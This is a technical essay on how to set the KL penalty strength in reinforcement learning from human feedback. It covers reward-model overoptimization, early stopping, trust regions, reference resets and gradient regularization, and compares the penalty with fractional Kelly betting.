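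With r = 0.1, the trained policy scored −1,428 in the traffic task, where the reference scored −1,004, and −169 in the glucose task, where the reference scored −80. This is surprising because a smaller r should keep the policy closer to the reference, and at r = 0.1 it should hardly move. The traffic results were good between r = 0.3 and 0.4, at about −740, and poor again at 0.9. Liu and colleagues attribute the failures at small r to excessive conservatism, but conservatism alone should return the reference policy. Errors in the estimated ratios or in the optimization probably contributed.

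Laidlaw and colleagues' weight has the opposite weakness, since it varies little with r. Between r = 0.1 and 0.9 it changes by a factor of 2.3, while Liu and colleagues' weight changes by a factor of about 20. A designer who uses Laidlaw and colleagues' formula therefore loses little by misjudging a moderate correlation, but also gains little from knowing it.

Extra knowledge about the true reward helped more than a better penalty did. In a variant of their method, Liu and colleagues assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with no negative weights. In the pandemic task, this assumption raised the worst case over such rewards to 0.65 standard deviations above the reference. The worst case fell to −0.17 when they added the political cost of lockdowns, a feature absent from training.

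### When the error comes from limited data

A correlation doesn't show what causes the error. If the cause is too few human comparisons, learning theory can predict how the error shrinks as data accumulate, and the best penalty shrinks with it. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) worked this out in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* for a version of DPO that replaces DPO's logarithm of q/p with the sum of q/p and its logarithm. This change amounts to adding a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty.

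Compare the trained policy with any other policy that the designer would have liked to find. Let C be that policy's *coverage coefficient*, which is 1 plus its χ² from the reference and measures how poorly the data cover it. Let e be the statistical error of the learned reward, which falls in proportion to 1/√n for n comparisons. Up to constant factors, the trained policy falls short of the target by at most

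e√C + βC + e²/β.

The second term is the bias from the penalty, which holds the policy back from the target, and more so when the target is far away. The third is overoptimization, which a smaller β makes worse. Their sum is smallest at β = e/√C, where all three terms equal e√C. Four times as much data therefore halves the best β. The best β is also smaller when the data cover the target poorly, because the policy has to move further to reach it.

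With C = 25, the best β is e/5 and the bound is 15e. A designer who doesn't know C can set β = e, which gives a bound of 31e. Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose the best β from data, because that β depends on the true reward and on the coverage of policies not yet found. Their formula for e also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. The rule is therefore more useful for adjusting β when the amount of data changes than for setting it initially.

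A KL penalty alone does not give the same guarantee. If rewards span a range of 5 and β is 0.5, the optimal KL-penalized policy can make an answer up to exp(10), or about 22,000, times as likely as it is under the reference policy. Adding the chi-squared term lowers the limit to about 11 times, up to a constant. Huang and colleagues give an example where every β for ordinary DPO either permits overoptimization or is far too conservative, while a suitable β for their method avoids both problems.

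All of this assumes that some reward model in the class being trained is right, so that enough data would remove the error. That assumption fails when labelers reward copying, as Ziegler and colleagues' did, and e then understates the error no matter how many comparisons the labelers supply. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies learning with an error that more data can't remove. It measures this error by ζ, the largest error that the best reward model in the class makes on any prompt and answer.

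They bound the *regret*, which is the total shortfall over repeated rounds of learning relative to the policy that maximizes true reward minus β times KL. The learner uses the same β, so the bounds describe how well it can do at a given β, but not which β to choose. The bounds contain explicit terms for ζ, and the main algorithms need ζ as an input.

The identity in the first section implies that a single round of training on a proxy whose error never exceeds ζ loses β KL(q_β‖q*) of the true penalized objective, where q* is the policy that the true reward would have produced. This loss is at most ζ²/(2β), which has the same form as the overoptimization term above.

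As a guide to β, ζ can overstate the effect of rare errors, whereas r can understate it. If one answer in 10,000 is overrated by 5 points and all others are scored correctly, r barely changes, but ζ is 2.5 even after the best constant shift. At β = 2, the bound then allows a loss of 1.56, but the actual loss is about 0.004 if all the answers are equally good.

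## Can early stopping or a trust region replace the penalty?

A designer could enforce the bounds above without a penalty by ending training once the policy has moved far enough from the reference. Gao and colleagues tested whether the penalty makes a difference by training with several penalty strengths, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. A stronger penalty made the gold score level off earlier, but all the runs followed the same curve of gold score against KL divergence.

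The proxy score, however, was higher at a given divergence in runs with a penalty. Some of this is expected, because a penalty discourages changes that increase divergence without raising the proxy. But since the gold score stayed the same, the extra proxy reward was all error. Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in their other experiments for this reason. They also warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training algorithm.

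### Why stopping early can act like a penalty

In an idealized case, the two are exactly equivalent. Suppose each update maximizes the expected proxy reward minus B times the KL divergence from the previous policy, with B large enough to keep each update small. By the formula for q_β, one update multiplies each answer's probability by exp(R(y)/B) and renormalizes. After k updates, the probability of answer y is proportional to

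p(y) exp(k·R(y)/B),

which is q_β with β = B/k. A run with no penalty toward the reference therefore passes through the penalized solutions one after another, and stopping after k updates amounts to choosing β = B/k. In the three-answer example with B = 10, stopping after 5 updates gives the policy for β = 2, with an expected true reward of 0.095. Stopping after 10 updates gives 0.033, and after 20 it gives −0.602.

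Real training doesn't follow this path exactly, because it estimates its updates from samples and all answers share the model's parameters. In one set of experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, a KL penalty still helped when training was stopped early. They trained Qwen 2.5 models to follow general instructions and stopped every run early based on win rates during training. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences for the reward model and also judged the final answers. Compared with no penalty, a tuned KL penalty raised the win rate against a set of reference answers from 12.8% to 16.9% for the model with 0.5 billion parameters, from 21.7% to 27.6% for the one with 1.5 billion, and from 44.2% to 52.8% for the one with 3 billion.

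This is hard to reconcile with Gao and colleagues' result unless the equivalence depends on the training setup, as their warning suggests. Early stopping is therefore only a rough substitute for the penalty, and it still requires choosing when to stop.

### A rule for when to stop

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule that requires only a limit on how much the proxy and the true reward can differ, expressed as an angle. It doesn't require observing the true reward.

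The angle comes from treating each policy as a point in space whose coordinates are the entries of its occupancy measure, one for each combination of situation and action. The policy's expected reward is the sum of these entries, each weighted by the reward for that combination. A reward is therefore a direction in this space, and expected reward rises at a constant rate along it. With finitely many situations and actions, the possible policies fill a polytope, a shape with flat sides. Its corners are policies that always take the same action in a given situation. For one prompt with three possible answers, the polytope is a triangle, and each corner is a policy that always gives the same answer.

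Suppose training always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. From a starting point inside the polytope, the path runs straight along the proxy's direction, and true reward rises too if the angle between the two rewards is less than 90°. When the path meets a face, it must turn and follow the face. If the new direction is more than 90° from the true reward's direction, true reward falls. Each turn points the path further from the proxy's direction, so the proxy rises more slowly and true reward becomes more likely to fall.

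Suppose the proxy rewards are again 0, 1 and 3, but the starting policy gives each answer a third of the time. The path first lowers the probability of the ordinary answer to zero, then follows the edge of the triangle toward the long answer. The table shows expected rewards for two possible true values of the long answer, when the ordinary answer is worth 0 and the good one is worth 1.

| Point on the path | Ordinary | Good | Long | Proxy reward | True reward if the long answer is worth 2 | True reward if it is worth 0.5 |
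| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Edge | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 2.50 | 1.75 | 0.63 |
| Corner | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 |

True reward keeps rising in the first case, where the angle between proxy and true reward is 11°. In the second case, where the angle is 71°, true reward falls after the path reaches the edge.

The rule follows from adding two angles. Let φ be the angle between a step and the proxy's direction, and let θ be the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward. The step is then at most φ + θ away from the true reward's direction, so it must raise true reward if φ + θ is less than 90°. This is the same as requiring cos φ to exceed sin θ. Since cos φ is the proxy gain per unit of distance divided by the proxy's length, training should stop when

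(proxy gain)/(distance moved) < sin(θ) × (length of the proxy reward).

The length is the square root of the sum of squared rewards, after removing any part that no change of policy can affect. For a single prompt, that part is the average reward over the possible answers, and subtracting it from each reward gives a length of 2.16 here. The proxy reward rises by 2.16 per unit of distance on the way to the edge and by 1.41 along the edge. The rule therefore stops training at the edge if θ is above about 41° and otherwise lets it continue to the corner.

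Karwowski and colleagues prove that if the rate of proxy gain keeps falling along the path, this stopping point has the best worst case over all true rewards within the angle θ.

They tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids and random networks of states, where they could calculate policies directly. They made each proxy by blending the true reward with an unrelated random one. Across 30,400 data points, true reward fell from its peak in 19.3% of experiments without the stopping rule and in none with it. The 19.3% figure depends on how they sampled environments and proxies, so it isn't an estimate of how often the problem occurs in real training.

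Stopping early lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the environment, and the loss tended to be smaller when θ was small. The rule stops as soon as any possible true reward within the angle θ could fall, even though most of the others would still be rising. In the example, a designer who sets θ at 45° stops at the edge and gives up the last 0.25 points if the long answer is really worth 2.

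Setting θ too low is worse than setting it too high, because an underestimate removes the guarantee, while an overestimate only makes training stop too soon. If the actual angle is 71° and the designer assumes 30°, training continues to the corner, as it would without a stopping rule. Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that an underestimate can, in the worst case, let true reward fall as far as it would under unrestrained optimization.

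### The angle and the correlation

Karwowski and colleagues also give a penalized version, which searches over all policies instead of choosing a point on one path. It splits a policy's occupancy measure into parts parallel and perpendicular to the proxy, then penalizes the size of the perpendicular part with weight tan(θ) times the length of the proxy.

For a single prompt, the mathematics matches that of the correlation-based weights, with every possible answer counted equally. The cosine of the angle θ is then the correlation r between the two rewards, so sin θ is √(1−r²), the weight Laidlaw and colleagues use, and tan θ is √(1−r²)/r, the weight Liu and colleagues use. At an angle of 60°, r is 0.5 and tan θ is 1.73.

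But counting every answer equally makes a large difference. In the original three-answer example, where the long answer is worth −1, the correlation over reference outputs is 0.40 but the angle is 131°, because the long answer makes up 1% of the reference policy's outputs and a third of the possible answers. A designer therefore can't measure r on a language model's outputs and convert it into θ. Most possible strings of text are gibberish, so θ would mainly reflect how the two rewards score gibberish. This makes the weights based on reference outputs more useful for language models, even though the stopping rule is easier to picture.

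### Trust regions limit speed

Unlike the penalty, a trust region measures movement from the previous policy. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) introduced TRPO, which caps the average KL divergence between the policies before and after each update. The cap is needed because TRPO estimates each action's value from the old policy's behavior, and these estimates become unreliable as the new policy moves away from the old one.

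"Trust Region Policy Optimization" (TRPO) proves that expected reward cannot fall if each update maximizes the estimated gain minus C times the largest KL divergence between the old and new policies in any state. C is 4εγ/(1−γ)², where γ is the discount factor and ε is the largest amount by which any action is better or worse than the policy's average. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, C is about 39,600 per nat, which would make updates tiny. TRPO therefore replaces the penalty with a cap on KL divergence, which the designer chooses. The theorem applies to whatever reward the algorithm is optimizing, so with an imperfect proxy it guarantees only that the expected proxy reward won't fall.

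PPO, the algorithm in Gao and colleagues' experiments, replaces the cap with a simpler method called clipping. Clipping removes the incentive to push the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one outside a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. After each round of updates, the new policy becomes the old one and the ratio starts again at 1. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) reports results on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Training averaged 0.82 with clipping, 0.74 with the best version of a KL penalty toward the previous policy, and −0.39 with no limit. The simulator's reward was itself the objective in these tasks, so the improvement came from stability and was unrelated to reward error.

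Clipping is also a loose limit. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) points out that clipping neither strictly bounds the ratio nor enforces any particular divergence. For language models, PPO applies the ratio to each token separately, so even if no token's ratio exceeded 1.2, the probability of a 1,000-token answer could rise by a factor of 1.2^1000, or about 10^79, in one round.

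A strict limit on each update would still not limit the total distance from the reference. In the idealized run with B = 10, no update moves the policy more than 0.01 nats, and the divergences of the 20 updates add up to only 0.11 nats, yet the policy ends up 2.8 nats from the reference. KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so small steps in the same direction produce a total divergence larger than the sum of their individual divergences. If the proxy is normally distributed, k updates of δ nats each move the policy k²δ nats from the reference. Fifty updates of 0.02 nats, about the size of PPO's first update on a simulated hopping robot, would move it 50 nats.

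A trust region therefore controls the speed of training, so the designer still has to decide when to stop. This fits the Pythia runs described earlier that dropped the reference policy and became severely overoptimized despite very tight limits on each update. But slower training may have its own benefit. Gao and colleagues note that PPO's limit on each update seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, but did not know why.

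### Resetting the reference

A designer can also keep the penalty but update the reference policy during training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report on unusually long training of reasoning models, found that the KL term increasingly dominated the loss and made updates smaller. It addressed this by periodically replacing the reference with a recent copy of the policy and restarting the optimizer.

If each round of training reaches its optimum before the next reset, it multiplies every answer's probability by exp(R(y)/β) and renormalizes, as each update did in the idealized case of early stopping. After i rounds, the policy is therefore the optimum of a single round with coefficient β/i. For example, four rounds at β = 2 reach the same policy as one round at β = 0.5, so the restraint relative to the original policy is a quarter as strong even though β stays fixed.

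There are good reasons to reset the reference policy when the reward is accurate. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies how many attempts a model needs, on average, to produce a best answer. In one example, the starting model needs at most six. Ordinary policy-gradient training then makes the best answer exponentially rare even as expected reward rises, and needs exponentially many steps to recover. A penalty toward the starting model doesn't prevent this, because the penalty has to be weak to allow a nearly optimal policy. Resets allow a strong penalty in each round, which keeps the best answers within reach, while still letting the policy move as far as necessary over many rounds. But the policy reaches the optimum of the training reward, which the designer wants to avoid if that reward is a flawed proxy.

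The experiments by Ackermann and colleagues complicate this picture. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts, and an 8-billion-parameter "gold" reward model stood in for the true reward. The table shows how often the gold model scored each model's summary above the reference summary.

| Model | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
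| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, resetting the reference did better than keeping it fixed at every β tested, including weaker penalties. After five rounds, resets at β = 0.3 should have an optimum similar to that of a fixed reference at β = 0.06. The proxy scores were similar at that stage, but the gold score was much higher with resets.

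Ackermann and colleagues also tested whether resets worked only because they relaxed the penalty gradually. They kept the original reference and used β/i in round i, which gave each round the same optimum as it would have with resets. This schedule did better than a constant β, but not as well as resets. The β/i formula is therefore a reliable guide to how much restraint remains in theory, but it doesn't determine which policy training finds.

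The advantage did not appear in the general-instruction experiments, where resets won 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2% of comparisons at the three model sizes. These win rates are about the same as the ordinary KL penalty's for the two smaller models and 3.6 points lower for the largest.

### Using both reference points

*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* combines a penalty for moving away from the starting policy with one for moving away from the current policy. Standard PPO for language models applies these two restraints separately, so each update has to stay close to both policies. As the current policy moves away from the starting one, the region that satisfies both limits shrinks.

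The combined method penalizes divergence from the starting policy p with weight αβ and from the current policy q_t with weight (1−α)β. This is equivalent to a single penalty, with weight β, on divergence from a blend of the two policies proportional to p(y)^α · q_t(y)^(1−α). The optimal next policy is this blend multiplied by exp(R(y)/β) and renormalized.

Applying that formula repeatedly shows what each part of the penalty does. After t exact updates, the policy is q_β with an effective coefficient of

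αβ / (1 − (1−α)^t).

The effective coefficient equals β after the first update and approaches αβ as training continues. With β = 2 and α = 0.25, it falls from 2 after the first update to 1.14 after the second, and eventually to 0.5. The penalty toward the current policy only slows the policy's approach to its final distance from the starting policy. That distance depends on αβ, the strength of the penalty toward the starting policy, and has no limit without that penalty. The designer therefore still has to choose how strongly to regularize toward the starting policy, but by setting αβ instead of β.

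In a helpfulness test judged by a 72-billion-parameter model, standard PPO's answers beat the starting model's 80.9% of the time. The combined penalty increased this win rate to 88.4%, and adding PPO's clipping increased it to 90.4%. Part of the gain could come from weaker regularization toward the starting policy, although the combined method also achieved higher reward at the same KL divergence.

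### Gradient regularization

Ackermann and colleagues explain the success of resets differently. After the proxy reward stopped rising within a round, the gradient of the expected proxy reward kept shrinking. As the gradient shrank, the reward model became more accurate on the policy's current outputs. They argue that flawed proxies often have sharp peaks, where a slight change in an answer greatly changes its score. If true reward varies smoothly between similar answers, such a jump must be an error, so training should avoid policies at these peaks.

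Gradient regularization does this directly. It drops the KL penalty and maximizes

expected proxy reward − γ·‖∇J‖²,

where ∇J is the gradient of the expected proxy reward with respect to the model's parameters and γ sets the strength. To estimate the effect of the new term, the algorithm moves the parameters slightly along the gradient, calculates the gradient again, and compares the two. In one setup this raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is minor beside the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the answers.

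In the general-instruction experiments, gradient regularization won 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2% of comparisons, more than the KL penalty or resets at every size. The difference was larger on grade-school math with a small language model as the judge. A 1.5-billion-parameter model started with 37.5% accuracy and fell to 1.9% when trained without regularization. It reached 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularization, though the researchers did not tune the strength of either method for this task.

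The argument covers only errors that form sharp peaks. A judge that consistently gives higher scores to longer or more flattering answers may produce no such peak, and Ackermann and colleagues concede that their method could even favor a broad region where the proxy is wrong. Their proof also assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, which language models don't have.

Gradient regularization also has a strength, γ, which Ackermann and colleagues had to tune in their RLHF experiments just as they tuned β. In single runs of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on summaries, the win rate was 48.7% at γ = 0.0003, 58.4% at 0.001, 55.5% at 0.003 and 47.6% at 0.01. Choosing among these values again required a gold model.

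## What does fractional Kelly betting say about acting on uncertain estimates?

A gambler deciding how much to stake faces a similar choice. The estimated chance of winning may be too optimistic, and a larger stake magnifies the mistake. A common approach is to calculate the stake that would be best if the estimate were right, then bet a fixed fraction of it. The size of the stake plays much the same role as optimization pressure, and in one idealized case the fraction converts exactly into a penalty coefficient.

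### The Kelly criterion

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who receives early word of results over an unreliable wire and can still bet at even money, so a win pays as much as the stake. Staking everything on every bet maximizes the gambler's expected wealth, but over an endless series it also leads to bankruptcy with probability one. Kelly instead had the gambler stake a fixed fraction f of current wealth. A win then multiplies wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. If the chance of winning is w, the logarithm of wealth grows on average by

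G(f) = w·log(1 + f) + (1 − w)·log(1 − f)

per bet. The derivative is zero when w/(1 + f) = (1 − w)/(1 − f), which gives f = 2w − 1. This stake equals the *edge*, the expected profit per dollar staked. In an endless series of bets, a gambler who stakes this fraction will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of anyone who stakes a different fixed fraction, and stay ahead.

If a bettor estimates the chance of winning at 0.60, the Kelly stake is 20% of wealth. The table compares this stake with a stake half as large, for several values of the true chance.

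| True chance of winning | Best stake | Growth per bet, 20% stake | Growth per bet, 10% stake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0 | −2.04% | −0.50% |
| 0.55 | 10% | −0.01% | 0.50% |
| 0.60 | 20% | 2.01% | 1.50% |
| 0.65 | 30% | 4.04% | 2.51% |

If the true chance is 0.55, the bettor is staking twice the right amount and wealth doesn't grow, while half the stake would achieve the maximum growth of 0.5% per bet. If the estimate of 0.60 is correct, half the stake still earns about 75% of the possible growth.

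These figures follow from the shape of the growth curve. For a small edge e, G(f) is approximately e·f − f²/2, a parabola that peaks at f = e and returns to zero at f = 2e. Betting c times the optimal stake therefore gives c(2 − c) times the maximum growth. Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve has the same shape, with distance from the reference in place of the stake. Ziemba and MacLean, in *Using the Kelly Criterion for Investing*, apply this to a card counter in blackjack with an average edge of 2%. Betting 4% of wealth on each hand would leave the player with no growth beyond the interest on cash.

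### Why bettors stake less

*Fractional Kelly* means staking a fixed share of the Kelly stake, such as half. One reason to do so is to reduce large swings in wealth, the most obvious drawback of full Kelly betting. *Good and Bad Properties of the Kelly Criterion* (MacLean, Thorp and Ziemba, 2011) lists this and other drawbacks alongside the merits. For small edges, halving the stake cuts the variance of growth to a quarter but keeps three-quarters of the growth.

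*A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (Ziemba, 2016) reports a simulation of 700 successive bets, each with a 14% edge, repeated 1,000 times from a starting wealth of $1,000. Full Kelly had a median final wealth of $17,269, compared with $8,043 for half Kelly, and it passed $100,000 in 166 runs, compared with one for half Kelly. But full Kelly lost at least half the starting money in 84 runs, compared with 10 for half Kelly, and its worst run ended with $18. The simulated bettors knew every probability exactly, so these results show the effects of volatility but not of estimation error.

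The other reason is that the estimates may be wrong. *Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options* (Lillo, Mazzarisi and Tsaknaki, 2025) simulates a stock whose price is equally likely to rise or fall by a factor of 1.5 in each period, alongside a bond that pays 5%. The best stake in the stock is 20%, but an investor who thinks the factor is 3 stakes 46%. By the paper's growth formula, that investor's wealth grows by about 4.7% per period, which is less than the 5.2% at the best stake and even the 4.9% from holding only the bond.

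In theory, fractional Kelly gives up some growth for safety, but in practice it often grows faster than full Kelly. In *Partial Kelly Portfolios and Shrinkage Estimators*, Rising and Wyner (2012) argue that estimation error explains this, since full Kelly maximizes growth when the estimates are right. Using a quadratic approximation to logarithmic growth, they prove that putting a fraction k of the Kelly stake into risky assets gives the same portfolio as shrinking every estimated return toward the return on cash, keeping a fraction k of the difference, and then betting full Kelly. Fractional Kelly therefore corrects for overestimated returns, even if the investor only meant to reduce risk.

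They tested this with simulated returns on portfolios of 25 stocks. One investor used shrunken average returns and an estimated covariance matrix, which describes how the stocks vary together. The other used raw average returns and the true covariance matrix. Over 1,000 trials, the first investor lost far less growth to estimation error, despite having only an estimate of the covariance matrix.

### The best fraction

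The size of the best fraction depends on how noisy the estimates are. Suppose the true edges of the bets on offer are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance s², where a negative edge means that the other side of the bet is favorable. Each estimate equals the true edge plus an independent normal error with mean 0 and variance τ². The bettor stakes k times the estimated edge. Growth is approximately the true edge times the stake, minus half the square of the stake. The average of the first part is k·s², because the error is unrelated to the true edge. The average squared stake is k²(s² + τ²), so expected growth is

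k·s² − k²(s² + τ²)/2,

which is largest at

k = s²/(s² + τ²).

The best fraction of the full Kelly bet is one half when the errors have the same standard deviation as the true edges, and one fifth when the errors' standard deviation is twice as large.

*Optimal Betting Under Parameter Uncertainty* (Baker and McHale, 2013) found that shrinking the stake on an individual bet did better than betting the raw Kelly stake, both in simulations and on tennis betting data. *Never Go Full Kelly*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the paper's rule for the fraction of the Kelly stake to bet as edge²/(edge² + σ²), where σ is the uncertainty in the estimated probability. The algebra is the same as for a population of true edges, but with a single true edge. Putting the estimated edge into this formula makes the fraction too large, because the square of a noisy estimate is on average larger than the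 square of the true value. If the true edge equals σ, the right fraction is one half, but using the average squared estimate gives two thirds.

Rising and Wyner's method gives a corresponding rule for investments. For one asset with a true average return of m per year above cash, a standard deviation of σ per year and n years of data, the estimated average has an error variance of σ²/n. The best fraction of Kelly to bet is m²/(m² + σ²/n). With m at 5% and σ at 20%, an investor would need 16 years of data to justify half Kelly and 64 years to justify 80% of Kelly.

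The fraction depends on which loss is minimized. Rising and Wyner minimize the squared error in the estimated return, while *Shrinkage estimation of Kelly portfolios* (Han, Yu and Mathew, 2019) derives a coefficient that minimizes the expected loss of growth. In a study of sports betting, Chu, Wu and Swartz found that the choice of loss function could change the stake markedly, but the stake was smaller than the original Kelly stake in every case they examined.

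### When uncertainty is not a reason to bet less

Uncertainty about the chance of winning doesn't by itself justify a smaller stake. G(f) is linear in w, so a bettor who considers 0.55 and 0.65 equally likely should expect the same growth as one who is certain of 0.60. In either column of the table of stakes, the average of the growth rates for 0.55 and 0.65 equals the rate for 0.60.

Bettors should shrink their raw estimates because large ones tend to be too large. Among bets with the same estimated edge, the average true edge is s²/(s² + τ²) times the estimate, since a large estimate is more likely than a small one to include a favorable error. Staking the full Kelly amount for the corrected edge is the same as staking a fraction of the Kelly amount for the raw estimate, so a bettor who has already corrected the estimate should not also reduce the stake to account for the same error.

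*Never Go Full Kelly* argues that even a well-calibrated bettor, whose 60% predictions come true 60% of the time, should bet less when the estimates are uncertain. A commenter replied that calibration already accounts for the uncertainty, so a bettor with logarithmic utility should bet full Kelly. The commenter's view is supported by the fact that G(f) is linear in the win probability. Baker and McHale's rule is for a bettor who treats a raw estimate as the true probability.

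But a calibrated bettor can still lose to someone who knows more. A bettor who gives each side a 50% chance in every match may be perfectly calibrated but would be foolish to bet against an expert.

### Averaging with the market

The same post describes a way to allow for what other people know. The odds in a betting market imply a probability, which is 0.50 at even money. A bettor who believes 0.60 and gives the market's probability equal weight arrives at 0.55. The full Kelly stake at 0.55 is 10% of the bankroll, half the 20% stake at 0.60. In general, if the bettor gives weight k to the original belief and 1 − k to the market's probability, the full Kelly stake for the weighted average is k times the stake for the original belief.

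The post derives the weight by assuming that the bettor's estimate and the market's are both normally distributed around the true probability, with independent errors. The best weight on the bettor's own estimate is then the market's error variance divided by the sum of the two error variances. This is the shrinkage formula again, because the bettor's true edge comes from the market's error. A bettor who is as accurate as the market should bet half Kelly, and one whose errors have twice the market's standard deviation should bet a fifth of Kelly.

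Averaging can be the wrong way to combine two beliefs. One person might put the chance that Bob is the killer at 40% because of a bloody sock, and another at 20% because of an overheard conversation. Someone who knew about both clues might reasonably go above 40%. Fractional Kelly can never produce an estimate higher than both beliefs, because a fraction below one always moves the bettor's estimate toward the market's.

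### Converting the fraction into a penalty coefficient

The comparison with training is a calculation from the formula for q_β, not a result from the betting literature. Suppose each nat of divergence from the reference really does cost β₀ points of true reward, perhaps because the text becomes less fluent or less varied. The designer wants to maximize

expected true reward − β₀ KL(q‖p),

but can train only on the proxy. Take the earlier case of independent Gaussian error, with s² for the variance of the true reward over reference answers and τ² for the variance of the error.

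Training with coefficient β then raises expected true reward by s²/β and moves the policy (s² + τ²)/(2β²) nats from the reference. The net gain is

s²/β − β₀(s² + τ²)/(2β²).

This is a parabola in the optimization pressure 1/β, just as growth is approximately a parabola in the stake. It peaks at

1/β = (1/β₀) · s²/(s² + τ²),

or, equivalently, at β = β₀(1 + τ²/s²). With a perfect reward, the best pressure would be 1/β₀. The error reduces it by the factor s²/(s² + τ²), which equals r², the squared correlation between the proxy and the true reward. In this case, r² is the Kelly fraction.

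The table takes β₀ = 0.5 and s = τ = 1, so r² is one half and the best β is 1.

| β | Gain in true reward | KL (nats) | Cost of divergence | Net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 4.00 | 16.00 | 8.00 | −4.00 |

A designer who sets β to twice its best value gets three-quarters of the maximum possible gain, but one who sets it to half its best value gets none. At four times the best value, the designer gets 44% of that gain, while at a quarter of the best value, the net loss is eight times the maximum possible gain. A designer who knows the best β only to within a factor of two should therefore choose a value toward the upper end of that range.

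Rising and Wyner's equivalence carries over too. Multiplying the proxy reward by r² and training at β₀ gives the same policy as training on the raw proxy at β₀/r². The reference policy takes the place of the market, because the resulting policy is proportional to

p(y)^(1−r²) · q₀(y)^(r²),

where q₀ is the policy that a designer would get by trusting the proxy completely and training at β₀. The better the proxy, the closer this blend is to q₀. One difficulty for bettors also disappears. If the bets on offer have a positive average edge, an estimate should shrink toward that average and not toward zero, so no fixed fraction of the raw stake is exactly right. In training, the target of the shrinkage doesn't matter, because adding a constant to every reward for a prompt leaves the policy unchanged.

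The warning about shrinking twice also applies here, because a reward model that minimizes squared error against true ratings learns to predict the average true reward of answers it represents similarly. With enough data, its scores are therefore already shrunk. If a one-point increase in the score corresponds, on average, to a one-point increase in true reward, the best coefficient is β₀, however low the correlation between the two. The factor r² is for a proxy that equals the true reward plus independent noise.

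### Where the comparison breaks

In betting, the Kelly stake follows from the odds and the chance of winning. In training, the corresponding quantity is 1/β₀, which exists only if divergence from the reference is itself harmful. Many designers use the penalty only to guard against reward error. If β₀ is zero, the best pressure in the Gaussian case is unlimited whatever the size of τ², because true reward keeps rising with the proxy, and multiplying by r² does not make it finite. The shrinkage argument can therefore only strengthen a penalty that has some other justification. A designer who takes β₀ from an earlier training run and multiplies it by 1 + τ²/s² may only be adjusting an arbitrary number.

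The reason for the curvature is also different. Kelly's gambler cares about the logarithm of wealth because he reinvests his winnings, so gains and losses multiply. In a contrasting case Kelly gives, the gambler's wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest, so he should stake the whole dollar each week on the outcome with the highest expected return. Training is closer to the second case, because rewards on different prompts add rather than compound. The volatility argument for fractional Kelly therefore mostly doesn't apply, unless the designer is risk-averse about the outcome of the whole run.

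A bettor whose 60% predictions come true 55% of the time can also discover this after a few hundred bets and stake less. A designer can retrain with a different β, but can learn similarly from the first run only if someone measures the true reward. A reward model's mistakes may also recur across thousands of prompts, whereas errors on separate bets tend to cancel out.

The formula can fail badly when the error is not independent and Gaussian. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.995, the proxy badly overrates one answer in 10,000. With β₀ = 0.5, multiplying the pressure by r² raises β by only 1%, to about 0.505. The overrated answers then make up two-thirds of the policy's outputs, and the designer ends up 5.1 points worse off than with the reference policy, after subtracting the divergence penalty. The best β is about 1.0, double β₀, where the overrated answers make up 1.5% of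 outputs and the net gain is 0.65.

The shape of the error matters less under light pressure. When β is large enough, the gain in true reward is approximately the covariance of the true and proxy rewards divided by β, and the divergence is approximately the variance of the proxy divided by 2β². The best pressure is 1/β₀ times the slope of a regression of true reward on proxy reward over reference answers. If the error is independent of the true reward, this slope is r². The approximation is useful only when β₀ is large enough to keep the policy near the reference, where protection against error is less necessary.

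Even when the assumptions hold, the designer needs to know τ². If τ² is uncertain, the best fraction is lower than the average of the best fractions for its possible values. Suppose s² is 1 and τ² is equally likely to be 0.2 or 5. The best fractions in the two cases are 0.83 and 0.17, which average 0.50. But the net gain is linear in τ², so the best single choice depends on the average τ² of 2.6, which gives a fraction of 0.28. The larger τ² has more influence on this choice because too much pressure does more harm when the error is large.

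An imperfect estimate of the uncertainty can still help. Dannenberg (2009), in *Portfolio Optimization Under Uncertainty*, simulated an investor choosing between two assets with the same true average return and volatility, one of which was harder to estimate. The investor's *Sharpe ratio* (average return above cash divided by its standard deviation) was 0.27 with the raw estimates, 0.37 after a correction for their uncertainty, and 0.46 with the true values. The corrected portfolio still did much better than the uncorrected one when the investor misjudged how uncertain the estimates were.

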